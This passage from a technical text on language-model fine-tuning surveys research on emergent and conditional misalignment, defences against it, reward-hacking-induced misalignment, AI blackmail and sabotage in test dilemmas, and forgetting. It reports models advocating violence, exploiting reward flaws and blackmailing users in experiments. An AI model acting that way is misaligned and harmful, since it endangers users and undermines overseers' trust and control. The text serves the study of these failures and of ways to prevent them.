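A loss mask removes a token's own term from the gradient, but the same parameters produce masked and unmasked tokens, so the coupling between tokens described earlier still applies. Suppose that raising one shared parameter by 1 raises the logit of the right date by 1 and the logit of the closing phrase by 0.3. If both probabilities start at 50% and training on the date alone raises the parameter by 1, the right date rises to 73% and the masked phrase to 57%.

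Saini and colleagues say that tokens with zero weight in their loss can still change through shared parameters. Gu and colleagues provide indirect evidence of how far such effects reach. They divided their training topics into those the model represented as close to the test topics and those it represented as distant, and trained a model on each group. Neither group contained the test topics, yet 73.4% of sentences on the test were correct after training on close topics and 68.9% after training on distant ones. This spread to new topics was welcome, but a change in an unjudged habit could spread in the same way.

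The trainer can limit changes to the probabilities of masked tokens by applying the mask only to the advantage and keeping the KL penalty at every position. The penalty pulls the closing phrase back towards its old probability whenever training on other tokens changes it. If the mask also removes the penalty, nothing in the loss directly opposes the change. Restricting which weights can be updated can also limit it.

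### What a mask can lose

Masking the greeting is riskier than masking the closing phrase, because the greeting may affect the date. In the earlier example, half the answers had a greeting, and the date was right in 60% of those and 40% of the rest. With a reward of 1 for the right date, the average push on the greeting's logit is $0.5\times0.5\times(0.6-0.4)=0.05$ per answer. Masking the greeting removes this push, so the reward no longer directly trains the model to use the greeting, even if it helps.

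Tokens after the judged span can't have affected a reward that depends only on the span, so masking them removes noise and loses no useful credit. A cautious mask for the Eiffel Tower answer would therefore cover the closing phrase but leave the greeting in the loss, since earlier tokens can affect the span. This is also a reason not to mask the working in a mathematics solution. Training only on the final answer would teach the model to produce better answers from whatever working it wrote, without directly improving the working.

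If a marked span is too wide, the reward still reaches some unjudged tokens, as in ordinary training, but a span that is too narrow can leave out the reason for the judgement. If one annotator marks "1889" and another marks the whole sentence, the wider span is usually safer, because "opened" and "Eiffel Tower" also determine whether the date is correct.

People can mark spans while they compare responses, but this takes longer than just choosing one. A labelling model is cheaper, but its mistakes affect both the mask and the choice of pairs. For a fixed number of questions, covering more topics seems to help more than asking more questions about each topic. Gu and colleagues got 69.0% correct sentences from one question on each of 2,682 topics, and 65.0% from three questions on each of 894 topics.

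## Testing prompts unrelated to the training

A trainer who tests a model only on factual questions won't notice if it has started ending poems with "I hope this helps". Masks don't rule out such a change, and an ordinary KL penalty restrains the model only on the prompts used to compute it.

The strongest evidence about drift on unrelated prompts comes from supervised fine-tuning on narrow sets of bad examples. This training uses no reward, so the results are better evidence of how changes spread through shared parameters than of how scoring a whole response with one number affects a model. Far fewer studies have examined reinforcement learning.

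In the best-known case, Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o to answer coding requests with insecure code. On prompts unrelated to programming, the model then suggested violence as a way to make quick money and argued for eradicating humanity, as Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues recount in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026). Broad bad behaviour that follows fine-tuning on narrow bad examples is called emergent misalignment. A coding test would have found only the insecure code. The broad misbehaviour largely disappeared when the user in the training data asked for the same code for a legitimate purpose, such as a security class, so the code alone can't explain it.

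### Building a before-and-after test

Domingues and colleagues built a benchmark called EMERGE to measure emergent misalignment. Its procedure also suits other kinds of drift.

1. Give every test prompt a subject, and drop the prompts whose subject matches the training data. A request for malware, for example, is too close to training on insecure code.
2. Have the original model and the trained model answer the same prompts, several times each.
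3. Score each behaviour separately. EMERGE has 3,202 test items covering eight behaviours, including deception, discrimination and sycophancy.
4. Train a control model on the same prompts with good responses, to see how much of the change comes from the bad responses.
5. Measure coherence, refusals and general skills as well, because a model that has lost knowledge may give wrong answers that look like dishonesty.

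For a model trained on a reward, the nearest equivalent to the control model is the run with shuffled rewards described earlier. The control matters because even good data can cause some drift. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models on human answers to chemistry questions. The most upvoted answers caused some broad misalignment, though less than the most downvoted ones.

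EMERGE expresses the change in each behaviour $b$ as a share of the room it had to get worse:

$$\Delta_b=\frac{r_b(\text{after})-r_b(\text{before})}{1-r_b(\text{before})}$$

where $r_b$ is the share of scored responses that show the behaviour. If deception rises from 60% to 77%, $\Delta_b$ is 0.17/0.40, or 0.425. A rise from 0% to 17% gives only 0.17. The formula therefore enlarges changes in behaviours that were already common, and a trainer should report the raw rates next to it.

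Across 13 training datasets, the average shift ranged from 0.565 for Ministral-3-14B to 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B, while the control models stayed near zero. Ministral also lost 6.7 points on tests of general skills, so part of its shift may reflect lost ability. EMERGE scores only coherent responses, and Qwen3-8B's share of these fell by 26.5 points, so its shift is based on a smaller and possibly unrepresentative set.

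Most studies report one number, the share of misaligned answers to eight questions that Betley and colleagues chose. This rate is a fair measure of how much a model changed overall but a poor measure of which behaviours changed. Across the eight models that Domingues and colleagues trained, insecure code produced an average rate of 0.00, although discrimination had shifted by 0.18. Among 1,317 pairs of fine-tuned models with identical rates, 68% differed by more than 0.20 on at least one behaviour. The rate also depends on which questions are used. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) notes that Betley and colleagues found 20% misaligned answers on their eight selected questions but 6% on 48 that they had fixed in advance.

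Adding prompts provides more information than adding answers per prompt, because answers to the same prompt resemble each other. If their correlation is 0.3, ten answers to each of 400 prompts carry about as much information as 1,081 independent answers (4,000/(1 + 9 × 0.3)).

### Prompts that carry a cue from the training

Some drift appears only when a prompt resembles the training data. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of which were for fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient. They then asked the model matched pairs of questions. It never gave a misaligned answer to a user bored on a road trip, but it did so 8.7% of the time for a user bored on a fishing trip.

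In another experiment, the researchers trained GPT-4o on insecure code mixed with ordinary helpful conversations. On the usual eight questions, the rate of misaligned answers stayed below 0.4%, even when 90% of the data was insecure code. With a system prompt to answer as a Python string, the rate was 22.3% for a mix with only 20% insecure code. Training on 10,000 helpful conversations after the insecure code worked better than mixing them, but with the coding prompt 0.41% of answers were still misaligned, about ten times the rate without it.

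Testers should therefore ask each unrelated question twice, once plainly and once with the format, vocabulary or system prompt of the training data. Both versions are needed because a habit can appear only when such a cue is present, or it can spread to prompts without the cue, as ChatGPT's habit of mentioning goblins did.

Nobody can think of every cue, so Murray, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Chunky Post-Training*, automated the search for them. Their tool, SURF, starts from a description of an unwanted behaviour and a list of prompt attributes, such as a restriction on the answer's format. In each round, a language model writes about 360 prompts, each combining up to five attributes, and a judge scores the tested model's responses. SURF then gives more weight in the next round to attributes that occur in the worst cases. In one case the researchers describe, Claude Haiku 4.5 answered no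 when asked whether 5+8=13, then gave 5+8=13 as the correct answer.

SURF looks for the worst cases, so its results can't show how common a problem is. To find out whether training caused the problem, a trainer would also have to run the prompts on the reference model.

### Why a broad change can be easier to learn

Surprisingly, a model trained only on bad medical advice can also give bad answers about other things. Soligo, Turner and colleagues (2026) investigated this in *Emergent Misalignment is Easy, Narrow Misalignment is Hard* by forcing a model to learn only the medical behaviour. After ordinary fine-tuning on 6,000 examples, a model gave bad advice in about 60% of its answers to medical questions, and about 40% of its answers to general questions were misaligned.

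Adding good advice from other domains did not separate bad medical advice from general misalignment. The model still became broadly misaligned when only a sixth of the data was bad. General misalignment fell to 0% when the bad advice was diluted 1:12, but the model then also gave bad medical advice less than 5% of the time.

A KL penalty computed on other domains did keep the misalignment from spreading to the general questions. The researchers had GPT-4o rewrite the medical examples as similar examples about subjects such as finance, with both correct and incorrect answers. Training then minimized the usual loss on the bad medical advice plus the KL divergence from the original model on the rewritten examples. The resulting models gave bad medical advice up to 65% of the time and misaligned answers to the general questions 0% of the time.

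The strength of the term matters. With a weaker term, general misalignment also started at 0%, but it appeared when the researchers scaled up the learned weight change. The model had learned the broad behaviour too weakly for it to show in its answers.

To see why ordinary training prefers the broad solution, the researchers compared the two kinds of model in three ways.

- Efficiency is the ability to reach a low training loss with a small change in the weights. They scaled each learned change to different sizes and measured the loss on the medical data at each size. The broad solution reached a lower loss, typically with a smaller change.
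- Stability is resistance to noise. They replaced the learned weights $x$ with $\sqrt{1-\varepsilon^2}\,x+\varepsilon y$, where $y$ is random and at right angles to $x$. At $\varepsilon=0.6$, for example, the result is $0.8x+0.6y$. The narrow solution's loss rose faster at every noise level.
- Finally, they took the narrow models, removed the KL term and continued training. The broad misalignment came back.

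Part of the gap in loss is expected, because the KL term made the narrow models optimize for something besides the medical data. Their return to broad misalignment is stronger evidence, because it happened after they had already learned a narrow solution that gave bad medical advice.

The researchers tentatively suggest that "give bad advice" is easier to learn than "give bad advice if the question is medical" because a model following the second rule incurs a large loss whenever it misjudges the subject. Suppose such a model recognizes 95% of medical questions, and gives the trained answer with probability 0.99 to those and 0.01 to the rest. Its average loss is $-0.95\ln 0.99-0.05\ln 0.01$, about 0.24. A model that gives the trained answer to every question with probability 0.9 has a loss of about 0.11, although it gives that answer slightly less often overall (90% against 94%).

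By the same reasoning, a model may learn to end every response with "I hope this helps" more easily than it learns to end only factual answers that way. These experiments didn't test harmless habits, so this is a guess. A trainer could guard against the habit spreading by adding a KL term on prompts outside the training set, such as requests for poems or contracts. This requires no rewards for those prompts, but it protects only the behaviour they bring out.

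### Five defences compared

Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2026), in *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, compared five ways to limit the spread during fine-tuning.

- A KL penalty keeps the model close to the original. Unlike the term above, it is computed on the training data itself.
- LDIFS penalizes changes in the model's internal states instead of its output probabilities.
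- Preventive steering adds an "evil" vector to the internal states during training. The vector is the average difference between the model's states when a system prompt tells it to be evil and when one tells it to be helpful. It already pushes the model towards the bad answers, so the weights have less reason to change in that direction. After training, the vector is removed.
- Inoculation prompting does something similar in words. During training, the system prompt tells the model that it is an evil, malicious assistant, which accounts for the bad answers.
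- Interleaving mixes examples of ordinary good behaviour into the data, here 5% extra.

They also tested a selective form of interleaving, called Interleaving++. It scores each candidate example by

$$s=\frac{L_{\mathrm{mis}}-L_{\mathrm{al}}}{L_{\mathrm{al}}+\varepsilon}$$

where $L_{\mathrm{mis}}$ is its average loss under several deliberately misaligned models, $L_{\mathrm{al}}$ is its loss under the aligned model, and $\varepsilon$ is a small constant. A high score means that misaligned models find the good answer unlikely. The method keeps the examples with the highest scores but leaves out refusals, which had made the trained model less coherent.

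The researchers fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on harmful code and on harmful legal, medical and security advice. The first three columns of results below are averages over those four datasets. The last two show accuracy after training on harmless tasks: arithmetic with redefined operators (averaged over three difficulty levels) and answering questions in Faroese.

| Defence | Misaligned answers, general questions | Incoherent answers, general questions | Misaligned answers, training domain | Redefined arithmetic | Faroese questions |
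|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18.8% | 18.1% | 35.7% | 34.0% | 41.6% |
| KL penalty | 1.6% | 1.3% | 19.2% | 0.3% | 44.6% |
| LDIFS | 18.8% | 17.8% | 36.0% | 34.0% | 39.5% |
| Preventive steering | 0.8% | 4.1% | 22.8% | 35.3% | 48.8% |
| Inoculation prompting | 11.5% | 14.0% | 34.6% | 35.6% | 43.0% |
| Interleaving | 2.2% | 18.5% | 35.5% | 33.9% | 40.9% |
| Interleaving++ | 1.0% | 13.4% | 36.3% | 35.7% | 40.3% |

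Learning the bad behaviour in the training domain counts as a success here, because the aim is to stop the spread without stopping the training. The KL penalty can also suppress this intended learning. It cut narrow learning by almost half and completely prevented the model from learning the redefined arithmetic, which requires answers to which the original model assigns very low probability. It did no harm on the Faroese questions, so how much it interferes depends on the task.

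Zhang and colleagues' experiments suggest another reason to look at both columns. In most of their runs, broad misalignment grew as the loss on the training data fell, so a defence that merely slows learning will seem to prevent drift. Slower learning does not explain the result for Interleaving++, which cut general misalignment by about 94% without reducing what the model learned in the training domain.

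Each figure for a dataset comes from a single run, so small differences between methods mean little. The general questions were also the usual eight, in three formats. Dubiński and colleagues found that mixing in good data can leave misalignment that appears only when the prompt contains a cue, and that inoculation prompting can do the same. GPT-4.1 models trained on insecure code with an "evil assistant" prompt also gave misaligned answers under harmless prompts, such as one asking for a truth-seeking AI. Kaczér and colleagues' results would be more reassuring if they held up on prompts with such cues.

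### Blocking a persona in the activations

In July 2026, Nadaf tested a more direct intervention. Before any harmful training, Nadaf gave Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct the same response twice, once with a system prompt describing the speaker as reckless and once with a prompt describing the speaker as careful. The difference in the model's internal states therefore reflected only the description of the speaker. The main directions of this difference form what Nadaf calls a persona subspace. The subspaces from four unrelated domains had an overlap of 0.51, compared with 0.0008 for random subspaces.

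If the columns of $U$ are perpendicular unit vectors that span the subspace, projecting it out of an internal state $h$ means replacing $h$ with

$$h-UU^\top h$$

When Nadaf removed the persona subspace throughout fine-tuning on harmful data, the share of broadly misaligned answers fell from 27.7% to 0%. Removing a random subspace of the same size left it at 27.5%. Adding the persona subspace to the original model, with no fine-tuning, made up to 45.4% of its answers misaligned.

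Applying the same projection to the weight gradients barely changed the rate of misaligned answers, which was 26.6% with the projection and 26.7% without it. This is probably because many different weight changes can produce the same internal state, so blocking some leaves others available. The two experiments trained different sets of weights, so they aren't a clean comparison of activations with gradients. Still, a trainer can't assume that blocking updates along a suspect direction in the weights will prevent the behaviour.

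The projection also had a serious drawback, because it reduced the narrow behaviour that the data taught from a rate of 0.90 to zero. Nadaf measured the narrow and broad behaviours on the same alignment scale, so some fall was inevitable, but the experiment doesn't show that the method can block the spread without also suppressing the narrow behaviour. The KL term on other domains did better in that respect.

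### Length, format and distance

Some reported effects have turned out to depend on superficial properties of the data. Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, trained a model on risky financial advice, then on safe advice, then on risky advice again. Just 40 safe examples seemed to remove the misalignment, and the second round of risky advice didn't bring it back. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. When the researchers matched the lengths, the rapid recovery largely disappeared, and the second round made the model misaligned again. They still reproduced emergent misalignment, so their result mainly casts doubt on claims about how easily it can be reversed.

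In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (August 2026), Li, Dai and colleagues argue that emergent misalignment is ordinary generalization, strongest on prompts that the model already represented as similar to the training data. For 822 user prompts, they measured the distance in the original model's internal states between each prompt and the average training prompt. They then fine-tuned the model and scored how harmful its answers were. Prompts closer to the training data tended to get more harmful answers, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 between distance and harmfulness over 12 combinations of model and dataset. They used the best-performing layer in each case and averaged the scores over groups of up to 20 prompts, so single prompts are probably less predictable.

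Test prompts can also differ from the training data in format. When Li and colleagues rewrote harmful advice as code, or insecure code as advice, without changing the content, misalignment fell by 52.5% on average. They suggest that advice has more effect because most test questions also ask for advice or opinions.

Two results also cast doubt on the idea of a single evil persona. A model told to be evil in its system prompt was harmful regardless of distance, with an average correlation of −0.08 between distance and harmfulness. In one model trained on bad medical advice, removing its own misalignment direction cut misaligned answers from 4.5% to 1.3%, but removing the direction found after training on insecure code raised them to 15.3%.

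This conflicts less with Nadaf's results than it seems to, because the three fine-tuned models in which Nadaf found a strongly shared direction had all been trained on advice. Li and colleagues also found similar directions across advice datasets. A shared persona may explain how the behaviour spreads among prompts of one kind, and distance helps to explain where it stops.

Prompts on a different topic may still be related to the training prompts. A gardening question may be closer to a factual question about the Eiffel Tower than a request for a poem about the tower is, because both questions ask for a short answer. The coupling between tokens described earlier also depends on similar internal states. A test set should include prompts at several distances from the training prompts, and a low rate of the behaviour on distant prompts shouldn't count as evidence about nearer ones.

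### What reinforcement learning adds

Emergent misalignment also occurs when models are trained with rewards. Dubiński and colleagues cite work by MacDiarmid and colleagues on reinforcement learning similar to Anthropic's own, in which models that learned to exploit flaws in the reward became misaligned more broadly. Inoculation prompting substantially reduced the problem. After later RLHF, the models were still misaligned, but only in some contexts, as the supervised fine-tuning experiments would suggest.

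Defences that work in supervised fine-tuning may fail when a model is trained with rewards. Kaczér and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on mathematics with GRPO, which raised its accuracy from 66.3% to 90.7%. With preventive steering at the strength used in their other experiments, accuracy fell to 38.3%. This may be because the model has to learn from its own responses, and steering with the evil vector made those worse. Accuracy was 87.7% with a KL penalty, 91.0% with inoculation prompting and 91.3% with 5% interleaved data. The researchers tested only whether the model could still learn mathematics, so the results don't show whether any of the defences prevents drift under a reward.

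The largest study of how trained behaviour spreads under reinforcement learning is about good behaviour. In *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) wrote realistic conversations that test traits such as honesty, openness to correction and concern for human welfare. They added a small amount of this data to an ordinary reinforcement learning mix and compared the result with models that had the same starting point and amount of training. The model with the added data did better on 44 of 53 other benchmarks, which covered deception, reward hacking, health advice and other subjects.

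Two further runs tested directly whether improvements spread between domains. A model whose added training conversations were all about health also improved on tests of deception and reward hacking outside health. Another model, trained without any health or science conversations, improved on health tests scored with physicians' criteria.

This is good evidence that reinforcement learning can change behaviour on prompts very different from those used in training. However, all 53 benchmarks compare the same trained models, so a chance difference between two training runs could affect many of the results at once. The rewards also targeted the traits that improved, so the study didn't test whether a habit nobody judged would spread to such different prompts.

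Jagadeesh and colleagues also fine-tuned their model on bad medical advice. Its behaviour outside health declined much less than a comparison model's. But the researchers acknowledge that the added conversations may not explain the difference, because the comparison model had been through no reinforcement learning.

### When good behaviour fails to spread

Good behaviour learned in training doesn't always carry over to other situations. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes Anthropic's attempts to stop models from blackmailing people or sabotaging work in fictional dilemmas. Fine-tuning Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 similar scenarios in which the assistant behaved well reduced the rate of misconduct only from 22% to 15%. When the responses also discussed the ethical reasons for behaving well, the rate fell to about 3%. But training on scenarios this similar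 to the test didn't reduce misconduct on separate automated audits.

A dataset less similar to the test worked better. In these conversations, a user faced the ethical dilemma and the assistant gave advice. Three million tokens of these conversations improved the test score as much as 85 million tokens of scenarios resembling the test, and the model also did better on the audits. The improvement depended on the quality of the responses. Before training, Claude had rewritten each one to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how it should behave. Without that step, the rate of misconduct was 19%.

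Most of these experiments used supervised fine-tuning, but some continued with reinforcement learning. Training on documents about the constitution improved behaviour, and the improvement lasted through later reinforcement learning on harmlessness. In another run, the researchers added tool descriptions to ordinary chat tasks that didn't need tools. This variety alone made the model improve slightly but significantly faster on the fictional dilemmas, where it does use tools.

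The same work shows that test prompts stop being unrelated to the training once a model is trained on similar ones. Anthropic had trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on scenarios like the dilemmas, and its blackmail rate was near zero. In situations far from that training, it still misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5. A trainer who responds to a bad result by adding similar prompts to the training data therefore needs a second set of unrelated prompts that isn't used for training or for choosing between versions of the model.

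## Forgetting, the alignment tax and updates that protect earlier skills

Drift on unrelated prompts can also make a model lose some of its skills. For example, a model trained to answer questions politely might write worse programs afterwards. Researchers call any such loss forgetting, and call it an alignment tax when it comes from training a model to be helpful, honest or safe.

### From InstructGPT to current measurements

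Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning*, cite two early papers on the tax, one from 2021 by Askell and colleagues at Anthropic and OpenAI's InstructGPT paper from 2022. As mentioned earlier, OpenAI responded to InstructGPT's benchmark losses by adding pretraining text to the training objective, which then became

$$J(\theta)+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal{D}_{\mathrm{pre}}}\big[\log\pi_\theta(x)\big]$$

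Here $J$ is the reward minus the KL penalty, $\mathcal{D}_{\mathrm{pre}}$ is the pretraining text and $\gamma$ is a weight. Unlike the KL penalty, the added term isn't limited to the prompts used in reinforcement learning. Its drawbacks are the extra computation and the need to tune $\gamma$.

Researchers now usually measure the tax as the fall in an average benchmark score:

$$\mathrm{Tax}=\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\big(c_k(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})-c_k(\pi_\theta)\big)$$

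where $c_k$ is the score on benchmark $k$. Kim, Lian and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Data Selection for Mitigating the Alignment Tax in Large Language Models*, average five tests, which cover general knowledge, instruction following, reasoning, programming and mathematics. They also report how much better the trained model ranks new pairs of responses. A tax means little without such a second figure, because a model that learns nothing also forgets nothing.

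A study's result can depend heavily on how it averages its scores. Sun and colleagues combine ten safety and capability tests by averaging the relative change on each. By this measure, their proposed method improved the result for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct from 33.98% to 42.74%. But about 86% of that improvement comes from SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, where accuracy rose from 0.53% to 3.03%. The original model scored only 3.33% on this test, so a difference of 2.5 points counts as a relative change of 75%.

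Definitions of the alignment tax also vary. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) counts both lost capability and the difficulty of implementing a safety technique as part of the tax. The survey *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) notes that studies of the tax measure different things. It recommends measuring safety, fit to preferences and usefulness together, without assuming that some loss is unavoidable.

### What can lower the scores

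Drift on unjudged tokens can damage a skill through shared parameters. An update that changes how a model ends its factual answers might also change how it ends a program.

A conflict between goals can lower a score even if training changes nothing else. Suppose honesty training teaches a model to say it doesn't know where it used to guess and was sometimes right. Its accuracy falls because of the behaviour that annotators rewarded, so a more precise update would not prevent the drop.

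A change of style can also lower a score while leaving the skill intact. Suppose a test asks when the Eiffel Tower opened and allows at most ten words. A model that answers "Hello! The Eiffel Tower opened in 1889. I hope this helps." fails because it used eleven words, although it knows the date and could have kept to the limit. New refusals can also lower a score without any loss of skill. Changes in style or refusals may themselves be collateral drift, so this cause overlaps with drift on unjudged tokens.

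Benchmark scores alone rarely show why a model's performance fell. When Sun and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with DPO on safety data, its average over six general tests fell from 49.3 to 40.4. Nearly half of the loss came from IFEval, which fell from 67.3 to 41.2. Many of IFEval's instructions are about format, so a change of style could plausibly explain that drop. The score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell only from 71.1 to 66.2. Sun and colleagues also list poorly calibrated refusals and the sensitivity of benchmarks as possible causes.

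*OOD-MMSafe* (2026) provides more direct evidence of a change in style. After safety training of Qwen3-VL, a model that reads images and text, punctuation made up 56.1% of the tokens whose distributions changed most. This doesn't show whether the model also lost skills.

One way to tell a lost skill from a hidden one is to try to recover it. *Retaining by Doing* (Chen, Razin and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work in which a carefully chosen prompt or a little retraining restored abilities that a model seemed to have forgotten.

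### Does divergence on the new task predict forgetting?

Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, looked for a quantity that predicts forgetting regardless of the training method. They trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on mathematics, chemistry questions and tool use, and a robot-control model on picking up a can. For each task they compared many runs of SFT and reinforcement learning with different settings. The reinforcement learning runs used a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure, with no KL penalty. They then tested the language models on six unrelated benchmarks and the robot on opening and closing drawers.

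Reinforcement learning improved performance on the new tasks with almost no loss on the old ones, while SFT reached similar performance only with substantial forgetting. SFT also changed the model's internal representations more. On random Wikipedia paragraphs, their similarity to the original model's representations was 0.56 after SFT and 0.94 after reinforcement learning, where 1 means identical structure. Changed formatting is therefore unlikely to explain all of the difference in forgetting.

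The researchers propose that forgetting depends on how far the model has moved on the new task's prompts:

$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\text{new task}}\;D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)\big)$$

This KL divergence takes the two models in the opposite order from the usual KL penalty. A trainer can estimate it during training without data on older skills.

The best fit comes from a toy task in which a small network learned to label images of handwritten digits as even or odd, with any digit of the right parity counted as correct. Forgetting meant lost accuracy on images of clothing. A quadratic curve in the KL divergence explained 96% of the variation in forgetting. Computing the divergence with the two models in the usual order gave almost as good a fit ($R^2=0.93$), while using the total size of the weight changes gave a much worse one ($R^2=0.34$). For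 the language models, the KL fit had an $R^2$ of 0.71. The robot results show the same tradeoff between old and new tasks, but the 96% figure doesn't apply to them.

The toy task also let the researchers test more than correlation. They calculated which correct labels would move the network least and used SFT to train on those. The network then forgot less than it did with reinforcement learning. SFT on the outputs of a network that had already been through reinforcement learning caused about as little forgetting as reinforcement learning itself. Forgetting therefore depended more on what the network learned to produce than on the algorithm.

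Reinforcement learning tends to make small changes because it reweights answers that the model already gives. Suppose the reference model gives the right Eiffel Tower date half the time and adds the closing phrase to half of its right answers. If the trained model is always right and still adds the phrase half the time, its divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ is $\ln 2$, or 0.69. If it also adds the phrase every time, the divergence is $\ln 4$, or 1.39. SFT on examples that all contain the phrase leads to the larger divergence. Reinforcement learning with a check on the date leads to the smaller one, apart from the effects of noise and shared parameters.

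Shenfeld and colleagues prove a version of this for right-or-wrong rewards. Under certain conditions, policy-gradient training converges to the distribution closest to the starting model among those that give only right answers. Neural networks don't meet these conditions exactly, so the proof explains a tendency but doesn't guarantee it.

### The case for on-policy data

Chen and colleagues also found that reinforcement learning forgets less than SFT, but their results are less favourable to the KL explanation. They trained Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 models of up to 8 billion parameters on instruction following (IFEval), general knowledge (MMLU) or Countdown, a game in which the model combines given numbers to reach a target. They measured the average drop on the other tasks, a set of mathematics problems and two safety tests. SFT used correct responses written by a larger model. REINFORCE, the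 basic policy-gradient method, used the 0 or 1 reward without turning it into an advantage. Each cell below gives the gain on the trained task, then the average drop elsewhere, in percentage points. A negative drop is an improvement.

| Training | Model | Countdown | MMLU | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | Llama-3.1-8B | 25.5 / 36.4 | 11.1 / 38.5 | 25.2 / 27.8 |
| SFT | Qwen-2.5-7B | 10.4 / 29.2 | 9.4 / 14.6 | 24.2 / 5.6 |
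| REINFORCE | Llama-3.1-8B | 7.5 / −0.8 | 8.6 / −0.1 | 17.8 / 7.7 |
| REINFORCE | Qwen-2.5-7B | 11.9 / −0.1 | 6.4 / −0.6 | 5.7 / 2.9 |
| GRPO | Llama-3.1-8B | 60.4 / −0.5 | 14.6 / −0.2 | 18.4 / 3.4 |
| GRPO | Qwen-2.5-7B | 29.2 / −0.3 | 8.4 / 0.2 | 17.0 / 0.2 |

For two smaller models, they also estimated the KL divergence that *RL's Razor* proposes as a predictor of forgetting. The correlation between the two was 0.52, so a straight-line fit explains only about 27% of the variation in forgetting.

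Some of this weakness comes from pooling different tasks. After GRPO on Countdown, Llama-3.2-1B had a KL divergence of 70.6 and had lost nothing on other tasks. After SFT on its own answers to MMLU questions, its divergence was only 39.3, but it had lost 34.6 points on other tasks. Within each combination of model and task, GRPO had both the lowest divergence and the least forgetting. But divergence did not reliably predict whether SFT on the model's own answers or SFT on a larger model's answers would lead to more forgetting. The kind of SFT with the higher divergence had more forgetting in only two of six cases.

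A result in *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization* (2026) helps to explain why the measure can fail. It proves that the divergence on the earlier task's data limits how much performance on that task can fall. For rewards between 0 and 1, a standard inequality gives a limit of this kind:

$$\text{loss on the old task}\;\le\;\sqrt{\tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\text{old task}}\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)\big)}$$

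If the average KL divergence per response is 0.02 on old prompts, accuracy on them can't fall by more than 10 points. The same divergence measured on new prompts doesn't guarantee this limit unless the new prompts are similar to the old ones. Later theory in *Denser ≠ Better* (2026) assumes a link between KL divergence on the new task and forgetting, so it adds no evidence for that link.

Chen and colleagues attribute the low forgetting to on-policy data. Removing the KL penalty from GRPO made little difference, except for Llama models trained on IFEval. REINFORCE mostly forgot as little as GRPO, so the advantage calculation was not essential either. SFT caused severe forgetting when the model had written the answers before training, but little or none when it wrote new answers at the start of each pass through the data.

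On their chemistry task, Shenfeld and colleagues reached the same conclusion about on-policy data. Training only on correct answers sampled from the current model caused about as little forgetting as GRPO, while SimPO, a relative of DPO that uses fixed pairs, behaved like SFT.

On-policy data does not always prevent forgetting. In a simulation, Chen and colleagues represented old skills and a new task as separate peaks of a probability distribution. The equivalent of reinforcement learning moved the new peak into place and left the old one largely intact, but even this method began to forget old skills when the target was far from the starting point.

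### What this means for whole-response rewards

GRPO and REINFORCE gave every token in a response the same credit in these experiments, yet they caused little forgetting. A whole-response reward therefore doesn't by itself cause a large loss of skills, at least when the reward is based on correctness and the model keeps generating the responses it trains on.

Wording can drift without affecting benchmark scores. Cheng and colleagues found that an update on right answers alone mostly boosted template and formatting tokens. Shenfeld and colleagues saw little forgetting after training on right answers alone. The models and tasks differed, but together the results suggest that stable benchmark scores aren't evidence that unjudged wording has stayed the same.

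Neither study of forgetting used a reward model trained on human preferences. If such a reward model gives an extra 0.1 points for the closing phrase, every top-scoring answer contains it. Even the language model closest to the original, among those that always earn the top reward, would then use the phrase every time. Fixed preference pairs can also increase forgetting, because they stop being on-policy as soon as the model changes. DPO will therefore probably cause more forgetting than GRPO, though trainers can reduce the risk by collecting new responses between rounds.

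On-policy training may gain little extra protection against forgetting from a KL penalty. *Overcoming Catastrophic Forgetting in Visual Continual Learning with Reinforcement Fine-Tuning* (2026) found that the usual penalty in the GRPO loss had only a modest effect on models trained on a series of image tasks. It instead proposes a retention reward that ranks responses with similar task rewards by how much forgetting they involve. If two answers give the right date, the one that requires less change to the model gets the higher advantage.

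### Projecting the gradient

Another approach is to alter the update itself. Sun and colleagues remove the part of each safety update that would affect a set of general skills.

1. Choose a small reference set for each skill to protect. They used up to 200 examples each for helpfulness and truthfulness.
2. Every few steps, compute the gradient of the loss on each reference set.
3. Turn these gradients into perpendicular unit vectors, the columns of $U$, and drop any gradient that is nearly a combination of the others.
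4. Replace each safety gradient $g$ with $g-UU^\top g$, and update the model with the result.

Suppose a model with two parameters has one reference gradient, $(3,4)$, and a safety gradient, $(2,-4)$. The unit vector along the reference gradient is $(0.6,0.8)$. Its inner product with the safety gradient is $0.6\times2-0.8\times4=-2$, so the part to remove is $-2\times(0.6,0.8)=(-1.2,-1.6)$. Subtracting this from the safety gradient leaves $(3.2,-2.4)$, which is perpendicular to the reference gradient.

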